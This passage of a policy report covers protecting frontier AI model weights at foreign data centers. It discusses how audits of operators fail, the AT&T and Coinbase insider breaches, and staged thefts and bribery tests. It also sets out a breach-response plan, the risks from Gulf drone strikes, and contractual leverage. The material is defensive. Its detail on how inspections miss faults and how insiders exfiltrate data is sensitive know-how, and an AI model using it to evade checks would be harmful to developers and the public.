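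Delve denies the allegations, which its founders called a "coordinated smear campaign", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its public directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain why companies describe their security in similar words, but not why auditors would reach the same findings at 259 companies. The accuser is anonymous, but DeepDelver published the leaked reports, so anyone can repeat the counts.

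Accountants were worried about this kind of work before the scandal. The magazine of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) warned in February that the push for fast, high-volume reports could reduce quality and objectivity (Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026)). In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) advised that any arrangement that limits an auditor's freedom to set the scope and timing or to obtain evidence can threaten the auditor's independence.

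In May the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work to treat reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as failing professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short schedule, should compare several reports from the same firm, often about five. A developer can make the same comparison when it has reports from two or more operators signed by the same accounting firm.

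### Checking the auditors

American accounting firms undergo a review by another firm every three years. In these reviews, 41 of 216 SOC reports (SOC 2 and related types) failed professional standards in 2024, or 19%, up from 15 of 214 in 2022, or 7%, according to AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025). The increase could mean that reports got worse or that reviewers looked harder. The failures were in the accountants' work, so the clients' security may still have been good.

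The reviewers also miss problems. The AICPA has experts repeat a sample of the reviews using the same files. In the random samples for 2022 to 2024 (the 2024 sample was incomplete), the experts examined 196 pieces of work and found that 75, or 38%, fell short of the standards. The original reviewers had identified only 48 of those 75, or 64%. Most of this work was on pension plans and government grants, not SOC reports. If reviewers missed the same share of bad SOC reports, the true failure rate in 2024 would be about 30% instead of 19%.

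The AICPA's results have improved since 2015, when the original reviewers caught only 40% of the problems in the combined samples. But after more than nine years of extra training and oversight, qualified accountants reading the same files as the experts still miss about a third of the faulty work.

The results of government inspections of financial audits are hard to interpret. In the United States, inspectors found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 26% of inspected Big Four audits in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The article casts doubt on whether the firms improved so much so quickly. Worldwide, regulators found at least one problem in 26% of inspected audits in 2022 and 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit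 inspection problems*.

The two series use different definitions and cover different firms, so they could both be right. But the American figure would also fall if the inspectors had become more lenient, and the published percentages don't rule that out. A developer that hires a second firm to re-check the first would have the same problem, since two firms that both report no problems may both be good or both be careless. To tell which, the developer needs to see whether they find faults it already knows about.

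### Tests with known flaws

Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao ran such a test on the payment-card industry in 2019. Online shops that accept cards may need an approved company to scan their websites regularly for weaknesses. The researchers built a shop called BuggyCart, to which they could add any of 35 known weaknesses, and submitted it to six scanning services. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and shops with serious flaws got certificates.

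The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping websites with a simple tool of their own and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from compliant status. Automated scans are the cheapest part of payment-card security, so the result is weak evidence of how well an assessor who spends two weeks at a data center would do. A developer can still use the method of planting faults, because it would know exactly what the assessor should find.

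In 2012, the economist David Rahman proposed a similar idea for monitoring employees. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the employer changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Duflo and colleagues could not secretly change a factory's pollution, so they used the repeated readings as a substitute. Planting a fault at a data center is fairly easy.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general used ordinary inspections to check nine contractors that had agreed in their contracts to protect sensitive military information, and found shortcomings at all of them. Between them, the contractors had failed to require more than a password for logins, protect data on portable drives, enforce physical security, limit access to what a person's job required, and supervise outside firms that ran their network defenses. Nine is too few to estimate how common these failures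 are among the Pentagon's thousands of contractors, but an operator's own statement that it follows the rules is clearly weak evidence, even when a government could penalize it for lying.

### Certificates, breaches and share prices

A developer would most like to know whether certified companies lose less data than similar uncertified ones. Researchers have more often measured changes in share price, because stock markets publish prices daily and companies hide breaches.

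Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, compared companies' share prices around the date of certification with the prices expected without it. Shares rose after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a basic British government scheme, and fell after 76 awards of ISO 27001, a much more demanding standard. An earlier study they describe found a gain of 0.72% after 111 American companies announced ISO 27001 certification. Investors may have welcomed Cyber Essentials because many British government contracts require it, and may have feared the cost of ISO 27001 or suspected an undisclosed breach. These explanations concern money and reputation, so the price movements can't show which certificate better prevents theft.

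The two studies of ISO 27001 in Sokol and Wang's review also leave the question open, because neither compared the number of breaches at certified and uncertified companies. One found no evidence of a link between certification and company performance, and the other found that certification weakened the link between opaque accounts and a share-price crash after a breach. Another study in the review found that companies had fewer breaches after their financial auditors' fees rose. This agrees with the Gujarat result on paying for proper work, although a company that pays more for its audit may also be spending more on security.

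The British government reports that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of that difference probably reflects who applies, since careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. These are good defenses against a stranger on the internet, but a technician with a badge and a portable drive would get past most of them.

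### What a sample of 25 can reveal

Even a skilled and honest assessor rarely checks everything. To test whether the operator approves every new login properly, an assessor might pick 25 access grants from the past year and ask for the paperwork. If a fraction *p* of all grants is faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty grant is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

| Share of grants that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 25 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
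|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | About 30,000 |

A sample of 25 access grants can reasonably show whether an operator is sloppy, because a sloppy operator makes the same mistake many times. TalkTalk's 40 Wipro accounts all had excessive access, so checking any one of them would have revealed the problem. But the sample is almost useless for finding the single login that a bribed administrator created for an outsider. It can also miss common faults. If 11% of all grants were faulty, about one sample in 18 would contain no faults.

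The figures in the table hold only if the assessor recognizes every faulty grant in the sample. If she recognizes 64% of them, the same share of faulty work that the AICPA's reviewers recognized, the chance of detection falls from 72% to 56%. If she then reports what she found only half the time because the operator is a valued client, the developer has a 28% chance of learning about the problem.

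The assessor can check every access grant instead of a sample. A program can compare each login, badge and key permission at the site with its written approval, and she can examine the mismatches by hand. The fictional site has only 182 people with access, so even a manual check would take only a few days. She should also check how the 36 people who could each copy the weights got their rights, starting with the 30 vendor engineers. She still needs to sample things that leave no complete record, such as whether guards search every bag.

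### What an audit cannot show

An assessor can establish that a control exists and worked when she tested it, but not that the people who operate it are honest.

| Claim about the site | How the assessor can check it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access has approval | Compare every login and badge with its approval | Whether the approver was honest |
| Nobody can release a key alone | Try to do it | Whether two custodians would work together |
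| Guards search people who leave | Send out a tester with a drive | What the guards would do for a friend or for money |
| Nobody has copied the weights | Look for unusual transfers and gaps in the logs | Whether someone used a route that leaves no record |
| The host state has given no secret order | Ask, where the law allows an answer | Whether the law obliges staff to stay silent |
| Nobody has taken a bribe | No direct check exists | Nearly everything |

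RAND's measures for SL4 include occasional integrity tests, in which a tester might pose as a criminal and offer an employee money. These tests come closest to measuring honesty, but each covers only one person on one day. Suppose two of the 182 people at the site would accept a bribe. If testers approach 20 people at random, they have only about a 21% chance of approaching at least one of them. Someone who would refuse $5,000 from a stranger might still accept $1 million or give in to a threat against a parent.

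Counting how many people report the offer is more useful. If 16 of the 20 tell the developer within a day, a real recruiter who had to approach several people would probably be exposed. If only three do, the developer should find out whether the others feared their managers or didn't know whom to call. Team leaders took part in the alleged conspiracy at TaskUs, so a reporting channel that led only to the operator's managers would not have been enough.

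These tests can do harm, because staff who discover that their employer tried to trap them may trust it less and report less. The developer should tell everyone in advance that tests will happen, but not when. It should not dismiss someone for failing to report an offer. It should also keep the offers realistic, because offering a technician ten years' salary while his child is in the hospital shows little except that he is desperate.

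A yearly visit has almost no chance of coinciding with a theft that takes half an hour. Audits help by finding weaknesses that last for months, such as an unlocked rack, a forgotten account or a guard post that is empty every night, before a thief uses them.

### A yearly audit for the fictional site

The costs below assume a fee of $2,000 per assessor per day, including travel.

| Part of the audit | Who does it | Days a year | Cost |
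|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of the developer's halls, keys and staff records | A firm drawn at random from an approved list | 60 | $120,000 |
| Twelve surprise visits by two people | Assessors who already live in the region | 24 | $48,000 |
| Repeat of a fifth of the full assessment | A second firm | 12 | $24,000 |
| Planted faults and a staged theft | A separate test team | 30 | $60,000 |
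| Total | | 126 | $252,000 |

The total is about 0.13% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so cost is a poor reason to skip any part of the audit for a developer's strongest models. For an old model on a few rented racks, the full assessment and a handful of surprise visits may be enough.

The developer pays the firm a fixed fee from an account outside the operator's control. The operator can object to a firm with a conflict of interest but can't choose the replacement. Each firm serves for at most two years in a row, because Short, Toffel and Hugill found that returning auditors report fewer violations. Following the Gujarat formula, the developer could pay 78% of the normal fee for poor accuracy and 117% for good accuracy, or about $93,000 and $140,000 for the full assessment. An assessor paid for every fault found would be tempted to invent trivial ones, so the bonus should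 fall for each reported fault that the second firm can't confirm.

**Surprise visits.** Factories in both halves of the Gujarat trial knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. An operator that knows the date can fill every guard post. If a post is empty 5% of the time, one unannounced visit has a 5% chance of finding it empty, while 12 visits at random hours have a 46% chance of finding it empty at least once, and 24 visits have a 71% chance. The contract should require guards to admit assessors within a few minutes of their arrival, at any hour, because an operator can fix many problems if it can hold them at the gate for an hour.

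A second firm repeats a random fifth of the checks without telling the first firm which ones. If the first firm invented the results of five checks, the second has a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them. With ten invented results, the chance is 89%. The second visit has to come soon, while the evidence is still there. To re-check the guards and escorts, the second firm can review camera recordings, if the operator sent copies to the developer while the cameras were running.

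Before the full assessment, the test team plants about ten faults, such as a login with no approval, a visitor's badge that still works after its end date, or a rack alarm that doesn't sound. The faults must not put the real weights at risk, so the team uses racks that are out of service and corrects the faults as soon as the assessment ends. If the assessor finds six of the ten planted faults and 12 real ones, she has probably found about 60% of the real faults too. That would mean there are about 20 real faults, eight of them undiscovered. The estimate is rough because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if someone is hiding them.

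In the staged theft, a tester tries to carry a drive containing 2 terabytes of random data out of the data center, or to send the same amount over the network. The developer learns how long the alarm took and who responded. A senior person at the operator has to know about the exercise in case the guards react violently. That person should not manage the guards and should learn the date only hours before.

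### Consent from the host state

Many of these checks would be crimes without permission. A tester who enters with a false badge may be trespassing, and one who offers a guard money may be committing bribery even if the money comes from the developer. Some countries also require a license for security work, restrict recording employees at work, or forbid foreigners from inspecting sites the state considers critical.

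Permission from one authority to test a site's security may not bind another. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings. Two Coalfire testers entered a county courthouse at night and spent the night in jail, even though they showed sheriff's officers their letter of authorization. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. This misunderstanding happened even within one American state, so a developer testing a site abroad should get written consent from both the national authority responsible for the site and the local police.

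Telling officials about a test in advance can reveal when it will happen. The developer can instead ask for year-long permission that lists the types of test but not the dates, and each tester can carry a copy with a 24-hour phone number. A state that issues an assessor's visa also knows roughly when she will arrive. Assessors who live in the region avoid this problem, but they depend on the host state for their residence permits, so a foreign team should do part of the work each year.

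Tests that the host state has approved reveal little about the host state. Its security service can leave the site alone during a year of inspections and act later. At a site like Stargate UAE, where the national security adviser controls the company building it, the official who approves the tests may report to someone with an interest in the result.

After Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf, a host state could reasonably refuse to let outsiders stage a break-in at a site whose guards expect a real one. The developer could instead plant a login fault and have someone who already has a badge steal random data. If the state refuses all surprise visits, the developer loses its best means of checking the guards, locks and escorts. It can still monitor remotely which machines request keys, but this may not reveal physical tampering, so it should keep its strongest models out of that site.

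## Detecting a breach and responding across borders

The developer also needs to detect a theft as it happens, which a yearly audit can't do, and know how to respond in the next few hours. Companies with offshore offices have usually taken months to detect thefts.

### How offshore thefts came to light

| Case | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk and Wipro, 2014 | Customers who got scam calls | Start of the thefts unknown, arrests announced 16 months after the first complaints |
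| AT&T, Mexico | The company's own investigation, after a colleague's suspicion in 2012 | 150 days from the first theft in this series |
| AT&T, Colombia | The company's later investigation | Regulator told eight months after the thefts ended |
| Coinbase, individual thieves | Monitoring, and a worker caught photographing her screen | Up to about four months, if the thefts began in September 2024 |
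| Coinbase, the whole campaign | The thieves' demand for money | 136 days by Coinbase's dates, about eight months by the plaintiffs' |

Customers would not notice a theft of model weights, because the model would keep working. Criminals might send a ransom demand, but a state would keep the theft quiet. The company would therefore have to rely on monitoring and on the thief's colleagues to detect it. Both gave early warnings at AT&T and Coinbase, but each company took months to understand how much the thieves had taken.

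### AT&T's call centers in three countries

The American phone company AT&T used to unlock phones for use on other networks for anyone who entered a customer's name and the last four digits of their Social Security number in an online form. Staff at a contractor's call center in Mexico could see both.

According to *In the Matter of AT&T Services, Inc* (2015), the US telecoms regulator's settlement with the company, three employees in Mexico opened 68,701 customer accounts without authorization between November 4, 2013 and April 21, 2014. Someone then used the details of 51,422 of those customers to request 290,803 unlock codes, almost six per customer. At least two employees confessed to selling the data to a buyer they knew as "El Pelon". *FCC Slams AT&T With $25 Million Fine for Phone Customer Data Breaches* (Rash, 2015) reports that officials at the regulator, the Federal Communications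 Commission (FCC), described the scheme as part of a massive phone-theft ring.

The thefts should have been easy to detect. From December to March the three accessed more than 11,000 accounts a month. If they worked 22 days a month, each accessed about 167 accounts a day, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour shift, in addition to the accounts of genuine callers.

AT&T also had warnings. In December 2012 one of its employees suspected that a worker at the same call center was passing on customer information, and the center dismissed the worker. A month later AT&T found signs of similar conduct by another worker, who left before it finished investigating. AT&T did not classify either incident as a reportable breach until it re-examined them in 2014.

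AT&T began its main investigation on April 3, 2014. On April 8 the call center questioned one suspect, gave him a polygraph test and took him off the job, but the unauthorized access continued until April 21. AT&T had copies of the suspects' hard drives by April 22, and told the Secret Service and the FBI on May 20, 47 days after it started investigating. The rules required that notice within seven business days of a "reasonable determination" that a breach had occurred. AT&T finished notifying customers on July 3 and stopped using the call center on September 28.

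Meanwhile, the same fraud ran in Colombia from February 14 to July 14, 2014, and in the Philippines from May 20 to December, according to *AT&T paying $25M to settle US action over data breaches* (Gordon, 2015). The Philippine thefts began on the day AT&T reported the Mexican ones to the FBI. In Bogotá, the thieves used the logins of three managers, who could see full Social Security numbers until AT&T masked the numbers in May. The two countries added about 211,000 accounts, bringing the total to almost 280,000. AT&T told the FCC about the Colombian and Philippine thefts in March 2015.

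AT&T removed the motive for stealing customer data in December 2014, when it stopped asking for that data before unlocking a phone. A developer can't make stolen weights worthless by changing a rule, but it can make stolen passwords and keys useless on any machine it has not registered.

The company paid a $25 million penalty, which Gordon reports was the FCC's largest privacy and data-security action up to then. It came to about $89 per account, or less than two hours of AT&T's 2013 revenue. The other duties probably mattered more:

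- AT&T had to appoint a senior compliance manager within 30 days, and assess the risk from call-center staff within 90.
- It had to check vendors before hiring them, write security duties into their contracts, monitor them, and penalize or drop those that failed.
- It had to look for suspicious account activity by staff, and prepare a breach response plan.
- It had to report any violation of the settlement within 15 days and file progress reports for three years. The security program had to run for seven.

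All of these duties fell on AT&T, because the FCC had power over AT&T and none over the workers in Mexico or their buyer.

### The dispute over when Coinbase knew

Coinbase and its customers disagree about when the thefts at its outsourcing firm TaskUs began and when Coinbase found out. The customers' lawyers say an agent in Indore started stealing data in September 2024, according to Weiss. Coinbase told the Maine Attorney General that the breach occurred on December 26, 2024, and that it discovered the breach on May 11, 2025, the day the demand for money arrived.

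In January 2025, between those two dates, TaskUs caught the worker with the phone and laid off 226 people. Claims Journal (2025) reports that six people told Reuters Coinbase knew of a leak as early as that month. Some of them said TaskUs had told Coinbase immediately, and TaskUs says the same.

Coinbase does not deny that it already knew about individual thieves, and says it warned customers whose data the thieves might have seen. It says it did not discover the wider campaign until May.

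Both accounts could be true, but Coinbase's definition of discovery favors the company. It almost certainly knew that 226 agents working on its accounts had been laid off, and a layoff that large, right after a theft, was a reason to suspect more than two people. Coinbase announced the breach on May 15, about four months after the layoff. It told customers in a letter that law enforcement had not delayed the notice, so the timing was the company's own decision (Coinbase).

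The plaintiffs also accuse TaskUs of "a pattern of concealment", citing its alleged decision on February 10 to fire its own investigators. TaskUs says it gave Coinbase all its evidence.

A contract for a site that holds weights should start the deadline for reporting a breach at the first unexplained access, not when someone understands the whole scheme. This avoids arguments over when the breach was discovered. The operator should also have to tell the developer the same day it dismisses or suspends anyone with access, whatever the stated reason. The developer can then treat one thief as a sign that there may be others until it has checked.

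### Arrests and trials in another country

In June 2025 Reuters could not determine whether police had made any arrests, and the Indore police did not answer its message. On December 26, exactly a year after Coinbase's official date for the breach, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, thanked the Hyderabad police for arresting a former customer service agent. "Another one down and more still to come," he wrote, according to The Week (2025). He did not explain how the suspect was linked to the breach (LexisNexis' *Coinbase CEO says ex-employee arrested in India*). Hyderabad is more than 600 kilometers from Indore, so the agent may have worked at a different site.

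Indian authorities pursue this kind of crime. In June 2026, India's financial-crime agency filed a money-laundering case in Delhi against six people and two companies over a separate fraud in which outsiders tricked Coinbase users, according to the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). American agents had already arrested one of the six, Chirag Tomar, when he landed at Atlanta's airport in December 2023, and a US court sentenced him to five years in prison. If he had stayed in India, US authorities would have needed India's help to arrest him.

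Help from foreign governments is slow. A suspect abroad usually has to be extradited, and many countries refuse to hand over their own citizens. The United States has an extradition treaty with India but has long lacked one with the UAE. Evidence moves through formal requests between governments, and a review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. Victims tend to sue whoever they can most easily take to court. Coinbase's customers had filed eleven suits, with eight more reported, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation considered combining them, all in American courts.

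In a fraud case, a late trial can still recover money and stop a gang that would have continued. Someone who has copied model weights has no need to steal them again, and convicting him doesn't recover the copy. A trial might deter other technicians if they believe they could be prosecuted too.

An arrest within hours can matter more than the trial. A technician carrying a drive has to get it out of the country or to a fast connection, and only the host state's police can stop him at the airport. Questioning him soon could also reveal whether the copy was complete and who has it. The developer should therefore press prosecutors to offer leniency for an immediate, full account, even if that means a lighter sentence than he deserves. All of this depends on the host state not being behind the theft.

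### A response plan for the fictional site

The AT&T settlement required a breach response plan but was written to protect customer records. The plan below is for the fictional 100-megawatt site. Some of its alarms have to go off at the first event, because there may not be a second. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Alarm | Automatic response | Who follows up | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key request with no matching repair or restart | Key service refuses it | Developer's duty officer at home | Minutes |
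| More than 1 gigabyte leaves in one maintenance session | Connection closes | Developer's duty officer | Minutes |
| Rack opens without a repair order | Rack erases its key and weights | Guards, then an escort pair | 5 minutes |
| Someone reports a bribe offer | None, so as not to alert the briber | Developer's security chief | 1 hour |
| Operator dismisses or suspends someone with access | Login and badge stop working | Developer's security chief | Same day |
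| Armed people enter the halls | All racks erase their keys and weights | Duty officer or the operator's shift manager | At once |

Responding automatically to alarms on single racks would take up little computing time. If each of the 600 racks sets off a false alarm once every two years, and reloading and checking a rack takes four hours, the site would lose 1,200 rack-hours a year out of about 5.3 million, or 0.02%.

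Stopping the whole site costs more and needs a person's judgment. If the 43,200 accelerators rent for $3 an hour each, a four-hour stop costs about $518,000. Suppose a theft would cost the developer at least $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. The stop is then worth it whenever the chance that it prevents a theft is above

$518,000 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 0.26%,

or about one in 400. An officer who waits until she is fairly sure has waited far too long.

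**Who can cut off the keys.** Any one duty officer should be able to stop key releases and order the racks to erase the weights, without asking the sales department or the operator. Restarting should take two people. This reverses the usual two-person rule, because a malicious restart could let someone steal the weights, which is worse than losing hours of service to a malicious stop. The officers should work in the developer's home country, and the developer should promise in writing not to punish false alarms.

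Erasing a machine's memory to protect the weights also destroys traces of the thief. The plan should accept that loss and rely on the login, badge, camera and network records that the site continuously sends to the developer. Investigators can then take a suspect rack out of service, seal it with locks from both the developer and the operator, and copy its disks. AT&T got copies of the drives 19 days after it began investigating, which left a careful thief time to wipe the drives. A local lawyer should decide beforehand who may question staff, since a foreign investigator may have no right to. If the police want to take a rack as evidence, the developer should confirm that it no longer holds a key or readable weights.

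**Notice to governments.** The developer should call its home government first, through a named contact it has already met. Whether to tell the host state at once depends on the suspect. If the suspect seems to work for criminals or a third country, the host state's police have the best chance of stopping the stolen drive. If the order may have come from the host state, early notice could alert the people behind the theft. The duty officer can't work this out during a breach, so the plan should list the signs that point to the host state, such as guards leaving their posts together or officials demanding entry.

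Legal reporting rules are too loose for a theft of weights. The European code of practice gives developers five days to report one. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

**Equipment.** Each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and the halls hold more than 800 tonnes of computers, so staff cannot evacuate them. They should leave the machines behind and make them useless to a thief. The racks erase the weights from memory, the developer destroys the site's key, and the disks that remain hold only encrypted files. If time allows, staff can shred any disks that ever held readable data.

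### What the strikes on Gulf data centers would have done to the plan

In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a third drone landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Local fire departments shut off the power and the generators while they put out the fires (The Record). Drone activity then disrupted the Bahrain site again (CRN, *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

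By mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026)). The company told customers to leave and gave no recovery date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Nobody has reported a theft from these buildings, but a similar strike on a data center storing model weights would bring unescorted firefighters into the halls and cut power to the cameras and rack alarms. The power loss would clear the accelerators' memory, but the disks would stay in a damaged building for six months or more, within reach of salvage crews. The developer must therefore be able to destroy the site's key from its home country, without help from anyone at the site.

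A developer can erase the weights at a site immediately because it has other copies, whereas Amazon's customers had to move their data out before they could abandon a site. It can even erase the loaded weights at every air-raid warning if the encrypted file stays on local disks, since reloading takes only about half an hour. The developer will be tempted to wait because erasing the weights interrupts service to the site's users, so it needs spare capacity in another region.

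A site can also lose its staff while its buildings are still standing. Within days, Amazon had temporarily shut its facilities and offices in the UAE and reportedly urged employees to work remotely (w.media, *Amazon, NVIDIA implement emergency measures in the Middle East*, 2026). *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war* (Kolodny, Elias and Palmer) reports that Nvidia closed its Dubai offices and some Google employees were stranded. It also reports that a drone struck the US consulate in Dubai, so a developer can't count on its government's local officials during the same emergency.

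The UAE is especially exposed because most of its workforce comes from abroad. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with over 90% in Israel.

Ten vetted escorts, each working about 34 hours a week, can keep a pair available around the clock. If six fly home, the other four would have to work 84 hours a week, and the operator would start sending people in alone or borrowing unvetted guards. The plan should set a minimum, perhaps eight escorts, below which the developer erases the weights even if no one has attacked the site.

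### Penalties, bonds and chips as leverage over the operator

A contract penalty is the simplest threat, but it is slow to collect, especially from a company with connections to the host government. A bond solves part of this problem. The operator arranges for a bank outside the host state to pay the developer a fixed sum if an agreed event occurs, such as a refused inspection or a concealed dismissal. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the fictional site earns about $1.1 billion a year, so a $100 million bond is about a month's rent. If the bank charged 1% a year, the operator would pay $1 million a year for the bond.

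Heavy penalties can give the operator a reason to hide a theft. Suppose one in five concealed breaches is eventually discovered, and the operator then loses the full $100 million. The expected cost of hiding a breach is $20 million, so an operator that cares only about money will report it if reporting costs less. The developer should keep the penalty for promptly reported breaches low and reserve the bond for concealment.

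Loss of chip supply is a larger threat, since an operator that can't buy new accelerators will fall behind its competitors, but it takes effect slowly. The site would keep the chips it already has, and if 5% of them failed each year without being replaced, about 86% would still work after three years. Those chips could also run a stolen model.

The US government, not the developer, controls chip exports. According to Just Security, it gave up much of its leverage over the UAE in July 2026, when it lifted the security conditions attached to earlier shipments to G42. Washington could still withdraw the UAE's favored status, but that would cause a quarrel with a close partner in the Iran war. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to make G42 a mostly American-owned company. That would put its owners within reach of American courts, which might give a developer more practical leverage than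 the chips do.

These threats deter firms much more than individuals. A technician who accepts a $1 million bribe loses none of the operator's bond and does not care which chips the operator can buy next year. Penalties therefore do little to stop a technician at the moment of the bribe, but they give the operator a reason to pay for vetting, escorts and alarms beforehand. They are useful only if the contract spells out those measures and the developer checks them.

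Punishing the firm can even make individuals less helpful. After the theft in Indore, 226 people lost their jobs, although TaskUs says only two had stolen anything. Workers who expect the same will hesitate to report a colleague. The developer should have the operator guarantee that honest staff keep their jobs after a report, and should pay a reward to anyone who reports an attempt to recruit an insider. Coinbase offered $20 million for information, but only after the data had been stolen.

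If a briber has to approach three people and each has a 20% chance of reporting the attempt, the developer hears of it 49% of the time. If a reward and job protection raise each person's chance of reporting to 50%, the developer hears of it 88% of the time, possibly before anyone has touched a server rack.
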